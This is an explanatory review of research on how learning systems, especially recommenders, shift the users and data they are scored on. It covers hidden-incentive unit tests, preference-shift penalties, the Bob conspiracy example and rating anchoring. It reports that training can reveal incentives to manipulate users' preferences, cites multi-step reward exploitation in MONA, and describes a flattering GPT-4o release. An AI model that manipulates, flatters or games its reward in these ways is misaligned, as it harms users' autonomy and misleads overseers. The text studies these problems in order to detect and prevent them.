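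Performative risk includes the effects of both kinds of shift in a model's error, but it does not show whether a particular training method will exploit them. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues raised that question in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a year before the first paper on performative prediction. They later introduced terms for the steps between an incentive and the behaviour. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve measured performance. It is *revealed* if the training method would lead a sufficiently capable model, with enough training, to learn the behaviour more often than by chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A model *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

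Engineers routinely rely on some incentives staying hidden from a model. For example, a model could get a perfect test score by memorising the test answers, but engineers hide this incentive by keeping the answers out of training. But engineers may not know which part of their method hides an incentive, and may remove that part while making an unrelated improvement.

Observing a large system won't reliably show whether training has hidden an incentive, because a model may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive if it is too small or was trained too briefly. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two "unit tests", tasks so simple that a model should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

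### A prediction worth getting wrong

In the supervised-learning test, a model predicts two random numbers at every step. Both have a mean of 0, so 0 is the best prediction for each. The first number has a variance of σ² when a hidden switch is on, and is exactly 0 when the switch is off. The second always has a variance of 1. If the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the switch is off at the next step; otherwise it is on.

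Predicting c instead of 0 for the second number raises the expected squared error on that number from 1 to 1 + c². A prediction just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected error now, but it removes an expected error of σ² at the next step by making the first number perfectly predictable. This reduces the total error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, for instance, a model that always predicts 0 has an average total error of 2 per step, while one that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number has an average total error of about 1.25 from the second step onwards.

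Ordinary training does not find this trick. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts each prediction in the direction that would have reduced the error just measured. On average, these adjustments move the second number back to 0. The reduction in error on the first number comes one step later, and by then the method takes the position of the switch as given.

### A game against one's own last move

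The reinforcement-learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. These are the rewards:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting now earns 0.5 more than cooperating. But the agent earns 1 more now if it cooperated last time than if it defected, so always cooperating earns 0 per step and always defecting earns −0.5. Cooperation stands for giving up some reward now for a better situation later, as a recommender might do by showing unpopular articles now to get an audience that clicks more later.

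The agent's training gives future rewards no weight, so defection is the correct result in this test. A training method fails the test if the agent cooperates more often than it defects.

### Why selection reveals the incentive

With ordinary training, models passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves a model. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it scores the learners, replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, and makes small random changes to all the learners' settings. The copies inherit the learned parameters as well as the settings, so this outer loop of selection acts directly on behaviour.

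With population-based training, learners often failed both tests. Failures were more common in large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well by improving its own future. They were also more common with short intervals, because selection then happens more often.

The outer loop scored each learner on the last step of the interval rather than on its total reward over time. But that score still reflected the learner's earlier actions. A learner's own training compares the actions available to it in its current situation, whereas selection compares learners in different situations, which their own earlier actions helped create.

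The following example completes one that Krueger and colleagues begin in their appendix. Five learners are all cooperating, selection follows every step, and there is no other training. Learner 1 then switches to defecting.

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Selection then copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 0.5 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | learner 1 onto learner 2 |
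| 2 | defects, −0.5 | defects, 0.5 | cooperate, 0 | learner 2 onto learner 1 |
| 3 | defects, −0.5 | defects, −0.5 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator onto learner 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −0.5 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator onto learner 1 |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −0.5 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator onto learner 2 |
| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator onto learner 2 |
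| 7 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | no change in behaviour |

Defection spreads at first because it brings a higher reward the first time. It then dies out because each defector's earlier defection lowers its next reward. Selection therefore favours the far-sighted behaviour, even though it is based only on the reward from one step at a time.

A longer horizon can also reveal the incentive. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the sum of rewards over the interval, agents learned to cooperate, but only if the interval was longer than one step. The interval in the five-learner example is a single step, so cooperation there must have another cause. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to have a good score and to be favoured by selection.

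### A myopic agent that cooperates without selection

Krueger and colleagues tested whether the correlation could be enough without any outer loop. They used Q-learning, the algorithm that Kasirzadeh and Evans used, but with no weight on future rewards. The agent cannot see its previous action, so it keeps just two running averages, one of its rewards for cooperating and one of its rewards for defecting. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the averages would be −0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and the agent would defect. But the agent usually repeats its previous action, so its rewards for cooperating are mostly 0 and its rewards for defecting are mostly −0.5.

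Occasional random defections still earn 0.5 and can raise the average reward for defecting above the average for cooperating. The agent then starts to defect, earns −0.5 each time after the first, and soon goes back to cooperating. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues plot, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It failed the test in 10 of a larger set of 30 runs, and the behaviour persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

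These failures occurred only from a contrived start, in which the researchers fixed the initial "previous action" as cooperation and gave the agent an artificial memory of having defected for a reward of −0.5. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. The result shows that setting the weight on future rewards to zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it is poor evidence that the problem is common. The guarantee matters because some safety proposals depend on it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use myopic training to prevent multi-step exploitation of a reward, and they found that exploitation returned when the reward included the simulated outcome of an action.

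### A news service that loses most of its readers

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, more often from a type with high loyalty to the service. A small neural network is trained only to predict which type of article the user will click, and the service uses its prediction to choose the article at the top of the page. The user then clicks according to their interests. Afterwards, the loyalty of that type of user rises or falls in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that article's topic always increases.

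The experiment consisted of 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, using matched random seeds. Every ten steps, selection favoured the learners with the most accurate predictions. With selection, accuracy rose faster and ended higher. The mix of users also changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically accounted for nearly all the visits.

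As Krueger and colleagues stress, the simulation guarantees that users will change, so the finding is only that selection made them change more. Selection might have done this without revealing any incentive, because it produces accurate predictors sooner, and accurate predictors show people articles they like, which raises their loyalty and concentrates their interests. The researchers therefore compared learners at equal levels of accuracy. Learners under selection caused more shift than ordinary ones above 60 per cent accuracy, but less below it. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong predictors can respond to the incentive.

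The comparison doesn't fully separate the two explanations. In this simulation, accuracy and shift increase each other, since a narrower audience is easier to predict. Learners under selection also reach the lower levels of accuracy sooner, when users have had less time to change, which may be why they show less shift at those levels. Another test would be to train the population on users who never change, then run it on users who do. This test, also missing from Kasirzadeh and Evans's study, would help because any shift that remained would be a by-product.

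The 60 per cent figure is also hard to interpret. Under the formulas in the appendix, even a user whose interests are as concentrated as possible picks their favourite type of article only about 24 per cent of the time, so no predictor could be right more often than that. The simulation must have used sharper preferences than the formulas describe, or a different measure of accuracy. The overall pattern held only when the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

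### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They train N learners in N copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy at each step. If N is larger than the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner visits the same copy twice before the next round. A learner that cooperates still improves the copy it is in, but the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Since selection depends on relative scores, cooperating under context swapping reduces a learner's own chance of being copied.

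In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen with ordinary training, and it stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation. It worked least well with ten learners and selection at every step, when agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

The method failed in the news simulation. Without selection, it slowed learning, and with selection, it made no clear difference to how much users changed. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this task, because the audiences in the different copies drift apart and the best predictions for one are wrong for another. But the result is also some reason to suspect that much of the extra shift under selection was a by-product of faster learning. If learners had caused the extra shift because they benefited from it later, removing that benefit should have reduced the shift, and it did not.

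### Do companies run an outer loop?

In an A/B test, a company assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares the results. A company that tests many versions of a recommender this way and builds on the winners is running an outer loop. This selection can reveal an incentive to change users if people stay with one version long enough for it to change them before the company measures the result, and if the change improves the metric.

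Language models now do much of this work at YouTube. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that modify the platform's ranking model. One proposes changes and scores them on stored data. The other picks the most promising changes, trains models with them, tests those models on live users and records the results to inform later proposals. The paper treats this as two nested problems, in which the ranking model learns to maximise a reward and the agents search for the design, including the definition of the reward, that does best on the company's main business metrics. The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with about one to ten for human engineers. People supply the initial idea and review the metrics at the end.

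YouTube's outer loop only partly resembles population-based training. It selects designs, while population-based training copies a learner's parameters along with whatever behaviour it has picked up, so selection has a stronger effect on behaviour. YouTube's ranking model also already uses reinforcement learning on what users do within a session, so it isn't myopic even without the outer loop. The outer loop adds a longer horizon, because the business metrics take days or weeks to respond.

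In one case the agents tuned four settings of the reward using live results alone. Within two weeks they raised a platform-wide metric by 0.05 per cent and a metric for one part of the site by 0.21 per cent, after engineers had spent months failing to improve both. Effects this small were statistically significant, so at YouTube's scale noise would do little to stop a system from acting on a weak incentive to change users. Wang and colleagues do not test whether any of the gains came from changes in viewers, and nothing in their results indicates that they did, but an engineer could not tell from the final metrics alone whether viewers had changed.

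Other companies are building similar systems. *AgentX* (2026) describes agents that propose, run and learn from experiments on a recommender in production. The pressure from such systems may be weaker than one would expect from the number of experiments. *RecHarness* (2026) points out that each trial is costly and noisy, and that freely chosen changes seldom succeed.

Some outer loops now explicitly select for changes in users, so the incentive is visible without a unit test. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes recommenders at Spotify that combine the chance of a brief listen with a forecast of the listening habit a person will form around an item. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looks for behaviour that precedes a lasting move from low to high engagement and uses it to rank candidates for live testing. About 4 per cent of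 low-engagement users make this move. These cases leave open whether users are glad of their new habits.

Selecting models by user approval can produce bad results even if users don't change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o partly because users in A/B tests liked it, although some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. The company began withdrawing it within days.

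The choice of metric also determines whether a company notices that it is losing users. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value*, used click records from 41,768 real users to simulate a streaming service that adds advertisements between programmes. Clicks per active user rose in the first week and later returned almost to normal, so the change looked harmless. But more people had left, and the total value of the remaining audience fell. An outer loop that scores versions by their average over active users does not penalise a version for driving people away.

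Years earlier, Google researchers had worked out how to measure changes in users. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) compares two groups that see the same version of the search page on the same day. One group has had that version for weeks, and the other is a new random sample drawn each day from people who normally see the standard page. Since both groups see the same page, any difference in how often they click on advertisements must come from how the long exposure has changed the first group.

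The daily sample works much like context swapping. A version that changes its users gains nothing from doing so in the daily sample, because different people arrive the next day. A company that chose versions only by their results on daily samples would therefore hide the incentive to change users, but it would also miss harm that builds up slowly. Google used the comparison to find such harm. Its long-term studies showed that people who see poor ads become less willing to click on any ads. After finding strong effects on smartphones, the company cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

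## Estimating how a recommender will shift preferences before it is released

Google's comparison detects a change in users only after they have used a new version for weeks. Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed forecasting the change before release. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, they train a model of users on past records and use it to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences. They then penalise the recommender for changes that depart from a baseline they trust. They tested the method only on simulated users.

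### From past choices to a forecast

The method represents a person's preferences as a vector, a list of numbers that can change at every time step. Each item is also a vector, and the person's engagement with it is the inner product of the two, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Someone with a preference of 0.6 for cooking and 0.3 for politics has an engagement of 0.6 with a video that is purely about cooking. At each step the recommender shows a set of items, called a slate, and the person picks one.

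Platforms record the slates of items they show and the choices people make, but they can't observe preferences directly. To infer preferences from choices, the method assumes a choice model, which is a formula for the probability that someone with given preferences picks each item on a slate. Here the probability is proportional to e raised to the power β × engagement, where engagement measures how much the person likes the item. The number β sets how consistently people choose what they like. At β = 0 they pick at random, and at high values they nearly always pick the item they like best.

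A neural network reads a person's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over their next preferences. The choice model uses this distribution to predict the next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the recorded ones.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers have it produce a slate of recommendations, simulate the person's choice, add both to the history and repeat. They run this simulation many times to estimate where preferences are likely to go. Earlier recommenders have already influenced existing users, so the researchers also use a second network to estimate these users' initial preferences from their later choices, and a third to simulate how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

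### Measuring the distance from a baseline

Forecasting a shift does not establish whether it is bad. Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts", rather than trying to define bad ones, and flag whatever departs from them. The crudest safe shift is no change at all from the person's initial preferences. The other is the natural preference shift, which is the change that would have happened without the recommender. Ideally, this would be how preferences change in someone who could see and take in all the available content. Nobody can do that, so the researchers substitute the preferences a person would develop under a recommender that picks its slates at random.

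Let x be the item a person chooses at each step, u their preferences under the new recommender and b their preferences at the same step under the baseline. The distance is

D = sum over all steps of the expected value of (x · u − x · b)

It is the engagement people have with the items they chose, minus the engagement they would have had with the same items if their preferences had followed the baseline. Suppose a person's preferences after using a recommender are 0.4 for cooking and 0.8 for politics, but would have been 0.6 and 0.3 under the baseline. They choose one cooking video and one politics video.

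| Item chosen | Engagement under induced preferences | Engagement under baseline preferences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political video | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.5 |
| Cooking video | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Total | 1.2 | 0.9 | +0.3 |

If they had chosen two political videos, the total would have been 1.0, and with two cooking videos it would have been −0.4, even though their preferences had changed by the same amount in every case. D is therefore not an ordinary distance. It measures a change only to the extent that the recommender benefits from it. This suits it to detecting manipulation, but it can miss an interest that faded because the recommender stopped showing videos about it.

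The penalised recommender maximises engagement minus a multiple of each distance. Write E for engagement under current preferences, E₀ for engagement with the same items under initial preferences and E₁ for engagement with them under natural shifts. With weights v and w on the two penalties, the objective is

E − v(E − E₀) − w(E − E₁) = (1 − v − w)E + vE₀ + wE₁

The penalty amounts to asking three versions of the person to rate each item and taking a weighted average of their ratings. In the experiments, all three ratings have equal weight.

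### What the simulated recommenders did

In the simulation, a preference is a direction on a circle, and content is spread evenly around it. Users' preferences start near 130°. Users tend to adopt preferences that they expect their feed to satisfy, though they also give weight to what they already like. Their choices are more consistent when their preferences are near 80° and much more consistent near 270°, where β, the measure of consistency, reaches 4 instead of 1. A recommender gets more engagement from consistent users, so it has an incentive to move everyone towards 270°.

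The reinforcement-learning recommender did this, driving users far from where they began and concentrating them in one region. The myopic one pushed them the same way, but less strongly. Under random slates, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted towards 80°. These are the average totals when the researchers trained and scored the recommenders with full knowledge of how the simulated users work:

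| Recommender | Engagement under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural shifts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The paper's main figures come from the last column. The reinforcement-learning policy scores 35 per cent lower than the myopic one (6.33 against 9.69), which scores 40 per cent lower than the penalised reinforcement-learning policy (9.69 against 16.05). These percentages are a poor guide to how much people changed. The penalised policy was trained to maximise this exact sum, so it should score highest, and because the sum can fall below zero, it has no natural zero point from which to calculate percentages.

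The distances are more informative. Subtracting the natural-shifts column from the first column gives 8.6 for reinforcement learning, 3.7 for the myopic recommender and 0.7 for the penalised reinforcement-learning policy. The penalty evidently works, at least on users like these. But it also reduces the reinforcement-learning policy's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper calls this 30 per cent loss slight, though a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree. The penalised policy's engagement is only about 8 per cent lower than the myopic recommender's.

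The last row also shows that, as a side effect, the penalised policy's items suit the users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), so part of its score comes from showing people what they used to like.

A real platform would have to train and score its recommenders with the learned model of users instead. Carroll and colleagues tried this too, and the model still ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one. However, it underestimated the shift that the unpenalised policy caused, putting the distance from natural shifts at about 5.0 when the true figure was 8.2. For the penalised policy, it estimated 1.4 when the true figure was 1.1. A likely reason is that the unpenalised policy leads users to preferences that are rare in the training records. If so, the forecast is least reliable for the recommenders that most need checking. A platform could use such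 a model to choose between two candidates, but not to certify that one of them stays below a fixed limit.

The researchers also had more helpful records than most commercial platforms have. They collected half of them using a recommender that showed a random slate 80 per cent of the time, which gave the network plenty of evidence about the baseline.

### If the choice model is wrong

The method depends on the choice model because the same behaviour can come from different preferences. Suppose someone picks one video over another 73 per cent of the time. They might have a clear preference (an engagement gap of 1) and choose erratically (β = 1), or a faint preference (a gap of 0.25) and choose consistently (β = 4). The formula gives 73 per cent either way. If the person later chooses more consistently but their preferences stay the same, a model with a fixed β will wrongly show a change in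 preferences.

When the researchers gave the network somewhat wrong values of β, its estimates of preferences stayed close to the best possible ones, which they computed with full knowledge of how preferences evolve. Larger errors in β worsened both the estimates and the network's predictions of users' choices. Platforms can observe choices, so engineers could compare several choice models and keep the one that predicts best. This comparison can't distinguish between models that predict the same choices but assume different preferences. The test also didn't vary the form of the choice model. The simulated users always pick something from the slate, whereas real people ignore recommendations, click by accident and close the app.

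### Tests on records from real users

*Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) came closer to real behaviour by training simulated users on real logs. Each simulated user first rated every item on its own, and the highest-rated items counted as that user's initial favourites. The researchers then compared two measures, how often the simulated users clicked and how many of those clicks went to their initial favourites.

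One experiment used 35,000 search queries and showed five results at a time. Listing results in order of initial preference produced a click rate of 19.6 per cent, with 84 per cent of clicks going to favourites. Trying every possible order and keeping the one with the highest predicted clicks raised the click rate to 23.2 per cent but reduced the share of clicks going to favourites to 55 per cent. Three standard ranking algorithms fell in between, with click rates just above 20 per cent and 72 to 75 per cent of clicks going to favourites. They partly reproduced the pattern of the click-maximising order because half of their training data came from it.

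The order of a list can redirect clicks without changing anyone's preferences, because an item looks better next to a worse alternative. Zhu and colleagues measured lasting preference change separately, using simulated users built from a games company's logs. Their measure runs from 0, if a user's ranking of favourites stays the same, to 1, if it changes completely. It was 0.77 under a reinforcement-learning policy that maximised clicks and 0.65 under a policy that followed users' initial preferences. Most of the change therefore occurred even under a policy that was not designed to gain clicks by changing preferences.

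The users who reacted in Zhu and colleagues' study were neural networks, so the evidence is too weak to establish their conclusion that recommenders can manipulate real users. A search through every order of items for the most predicted clicks will also find orders that the network wrongly predicts people will like.

In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023), Jonathan Rystrøm looked for a trend in actual behaviour, using Amazon book data from 1998 to 2018. The paper applies a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which is meant to capture how hard a recommender makes it for someone to change preferences. The barrier rose significantly over the period. But Rystrøm could see only a biased fraction of the data that fed the recommender, and Amazon's catalogue and customers also changed. The study had no comparison group without recommendations, so it cannot show how much of the rise the recommender caused.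 Field experiments can measure a recommender's effect by assigning people to different feeds.

### A random recommender is not neutral

Even a perfect forecast of preference shifts is only as good as the baseline it is compared with. A random recommender used as a baseline still influences people, because somebody chose the catalogue it draws on. If people come to like what they see often, random picks from a catalogue full of action films will increase their liking for action films. *SimUSER* (2025) reproduces this pattern in 50 language-model agents playing film viewers. After scrolling through more than 20 pages of only action and horror films, the agents tended to rate films in those genres higher and most dissimilar films lower. This finding is about language models, and the paper calls for further validation.

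Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analyse a simple model in which random content can polarise people. Preferences p and items q are both directions, and the inner product p · q is positive if the person likes the item and negative if they dislike it. After each item, the preferences become

p + η(p · q)q

rescaled to length one, where η is the person's sensitivity. People move towards what they like and away from what they dislike.

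If a viewer's taste points exactly halfway between two films, 60° from each, and a random recommender shows both equally often, whichever film comes first pulls the viewer towards it. The other film then appeals to them less and does not pull them all the way back. Over time they lean further to one side, until they like one film and dislike the other. A crowd of identical viewers splits into two opposed camps, even though the recommender does not personalise its choices or pursue any objective. Dean and Morgenstern cite an earlier proof by Hązła and colleagues that, in this model with constant sensitivity, content chosen uniformly at random almost surely polarises a population in the long run. If people behaved like this, the penalty of Carroll and colleagues would treat polarisation as natural and count against a recommender that prevented it.

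The penalty can also block changes that people welcome. If the worked example used jazz records instead of political videos, the person would have come to enjoy jazz they would not have discovered in a random feed, but the recommender would receive the same penalty of 0.5. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback because they designed the method to be cautious and know that their list of safe shifts is incomplete.

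Preferences also change for reasons unrelated to any feed. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well AI assistants keep up with users' changing preferences, draws on psychological research showing that preferences shift with experience, social roles and life events. The project also released records that follow real people's preferences over time, which might show how preferences change naturally better than random slates do. There is still little data-driven work on this, and *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* notes that one such method deals mainly with shifts caused by external factors rather than by the recommendations.

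*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting influence by capping how far preferences may diverge from a baseline, with one cap for each step and another for the total over time. Small, gradual changes are then not penalised. The proposal still needs a baseline, and the paper says that the appropriate one depends on a person's culture and stage of development. A cap also does not distinguish teaching from manipulation, since a good language course might reach the total limit in a month.

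### Holding preferences still

In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a recommender can maximise ratings almost trivially by picking any item the person likes even slightly and showing it repeatedly until their taste matches it. Dean and Morgenstern therefore propose a different objective, stationary preferences, which rewards a recommender for keeping the person's preferences close to where they began.

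Showing the item nearest to a person's taste still shifts that taste unless the match is exact, because each showing pulls the person further towards the item. If a viewer has one film 30° away on each side and η = 0.5, the first showing of either film moves the viewer 9° towards it, and repeating that film endlessly would move them the full 30°.

Dean and Morgenstern solve this by choosing items at random, with probabilities designed for each person. Here the right probabilities are one half each, because these films are close enough for each to reverse the shift caused by the other. (The films 60° away were not.) In general, the recommender chooses the probabilities so that the person's original taste is the leading eigenvector of the average of the matrix qqᵀ over the items it might show. This eigenvector is roughly the direction along which the items line up most strongly. Dean and Morgenstern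 prove that preferences then converge to the original taste with high probability, provided that people become less sensitive over time and the catalogue has suitable items on all sides.

The recommender must infer a person's original taste from their reactions to items, but showing them items changes their taste. Dean and Morgenstern show that noise-free ratings of sufficiently varied items contain enough information to recover the original taste locally, meaning that no nearby taste would have produced the same ratings. They leave noisy ratings to future work.

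The model also assumes that people change only in response to recommendations. But a fifteen-year-old will want different things at twenty, whatever the feed contains. A recommender that kept those preferences from changing would influence that person a great deal.

### Which preferences should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* what a system should aim for if it can change the preferences people use to judge it. They extend the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement-learning problem, with a set of possible "cognitive states" θ, which cover a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one θ to another.

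In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Bob currently values being shown it at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values being shown it at +100. No policy is best according to both versions of Bob, a situation the paper calls normatively ambiguous.

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks in effect scores each recommendation by the preferences Bob has at that moment. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist loses it 100 at the first step and gains it 100 at every later one, so it comes out ahead from the third step and makes the change. User tampering follows the same logic. The researchers also prove a more general result for cases where preferences can change from one set to another but not back. If the system can get a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever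 could before, causing the change is optimal over a long enough horizon.

Evaluating every outcome by a user's initial preferences seems to remove the incentive to change them, but it can fail in two ways. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when training starts, the system will keep him believing in them, even if he later begins to doubt them. An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the second failure. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. A system that optimizes for this initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to hate it.

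The paper compares eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Whose preferences judge the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores objections they had earlier |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock preferences in or make the later person miserable |
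| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that path, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if preferences change just as they would have anyway | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Can still reward influence, and limits what the system can do |
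| Privileged reward | One version that the designers judge correct | Designers have to make that judgement |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

The researchers class the 2022 method under natural shifts, so they are partly criticising their own earlier work. The problem appears in the case of the would-be poet, who would go on wanting to write if left alone. Judging by his natural preferences would therefore justify pushing him into a life he will hate.

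A new proposal, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), accepts a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as having the system do nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This allows some influence, such as teaching that a person welcomes both as a beginner and later as an expert. But in Bob's case only inaction passes, because the present Bob objects to any conspiracy content.

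We cannot tell from the mathematics whether that verdict is too cautious. If Bob's numbers stayed the same but the conspiracy videos were replaced with exercise that he dreads now and would come to love, many people would want the system to go ahead, although nothing in the formal model would have changed. People judge the two kinds of influence differently, and the model has no direct way for Bob to express a view about how his own preferences should change.

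Designers can therefore either restrict a system to actions that every version of a person would accept, which may rule out most of what makes it useful, or decide which kinds of influence are legitimate and risk being wrong. Carroll, Foote and colleagues reach this conclusion even though they assume designers know every possible set of preferences and how each action changes them. They also assume "doing nothing" is well defined. For a news feed, it could mean a blank page, a chronological list or a random one, and each would give a different estimate of how much the recommender had influenced its readers.

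## Ratings, labels and judgements that move towards a system's output

Carroll and colleagues had to infer people's preferences from their choices. A platform can instead ask people what they thought of an item, and engineers often treat the answers as the truth when they score a model. But people's answers can move towards the output the model shows them. The answers then match the model's output more closely than they would if people hadn't seen it, and a model trained on them is partly learning from its own output.

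### Predicted ratings as anchors

Anchoring is people's tendency to give estimates close to a number they have just seen. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. Higher numbers on the wheel led to higher estimates, although everyone could see that the wheel was random.

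In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) found a similar effect when they asked people to re-rate films. People who saw no prediction were largely consistent with their earlier ratings. Others saw a "prediction" that was their own earlier rating moved up or down by one point, and their new ratings tended to move the same way. People could still detect systems that manipulated their predictions. The shift may have come from uncertain memories, since they were recalling films they had already seen.

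Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, 2013) collected ratings immediately after people had watched or read something, which largely removed the role of memory. In the first of three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it on a five-star scale. Most also saw a predicted rating that was presented as personal to them but that the researchers had fixed at 1.5 or 4.5. Some saw it before the episode, some afterwards, and others before the episode with a warning that the system was at an early stage of development.

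| When people saw the prediction | Average rating after a prediction of 1.5 | Average rating after a prediction of 4.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, with the warning | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave an average rating of 3.22. The difference of 0.25 is small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers conclude that people give less weight to a system they have reason to doubt. That is plausible, but each group had only about 30 people, so the gap between 0.70 and 0.25 could also be due to chance.

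The second experiment used a working recommender, which predicted how each of 197 people would rate a programme they had never seen. The researchers showed each person the real prediction, the prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. Ratings averaged 0.40 stars above the real prediction in the raised group and 0.12 below it in the lowered group. People who saw the real prediction gave about the same ratings, relative to that prediction, as people who saw none.

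In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes shown beside predictions that the researchers had altered by up to 1.5 stars in either direction. On average, ratings moved by 0.35 stars for each star of alteration, and small alterations had proportionally small effects. The correlation between the alteration and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so a few people's ratings moved away from the predictions.

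*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), a later review by the same researchers, gives 0.35 as the general size of the effect. That matches the joke experiment, but the 0.52-star gap between the raised and lowered groups in the second experiment is only about 0.17 per star, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Adomavicius and colleagues report that it also occurs with films and songs, and when people see other users' average rating instead of a personal prediction. When participants could name their own price for a song, an extra star on the prediction raised their offers by almost 20 per cent, even if they had just listened to a sample.

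The effect seems to depend on the displayed number. Lists of recommended items had no detectable influence on later ratings unless they included predicted ratings. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), Adomavicius and colleagues tested several ways of displaying a prediction and found that graphics caused less bias than numbers, though no design removed it. Numbers caused more bias partly because a prediction has more influence when it uses the same scale as the rating a person is asked to give.

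### How anchored ratings flatter a recommender

A short calculation shows what anchoring does to a recommender's measured accuracy. Let t be the rating someone would give without seeing a prediction, p the prediction on display, and a the strength of anchoring. Suppose the person then reports

r = t + a(p − t)

The platform does not know t, so it measures the error against r:

p − r = (1 − a)(p − t)

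If a is 0.35, each recorded error is only 65 per cent of the true error, and mean squared error is 0.65², or about 42 per cent, of its true value, although the recommender is no better at predicting what people like. If a is 0.17, as in the television experiment, mean squared error still falls by almost a third. Under Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's formula, this reduction would count as steering, whether or not anybody's taste had changed.

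Anchoring can also make a worse model look better than its replacement. Suppose a viewer thinks a film deserves 2 stars, but the current model displays a prediction of 3, so the viewer reports 2.35. An engineer then uses the stored rating to test a new model.

| Model | Prediction | Error against the viewer's own opinion (2.00) | Error against the stored rating (2.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, displayed to the viewer | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
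| New model, not displayed | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.10 |

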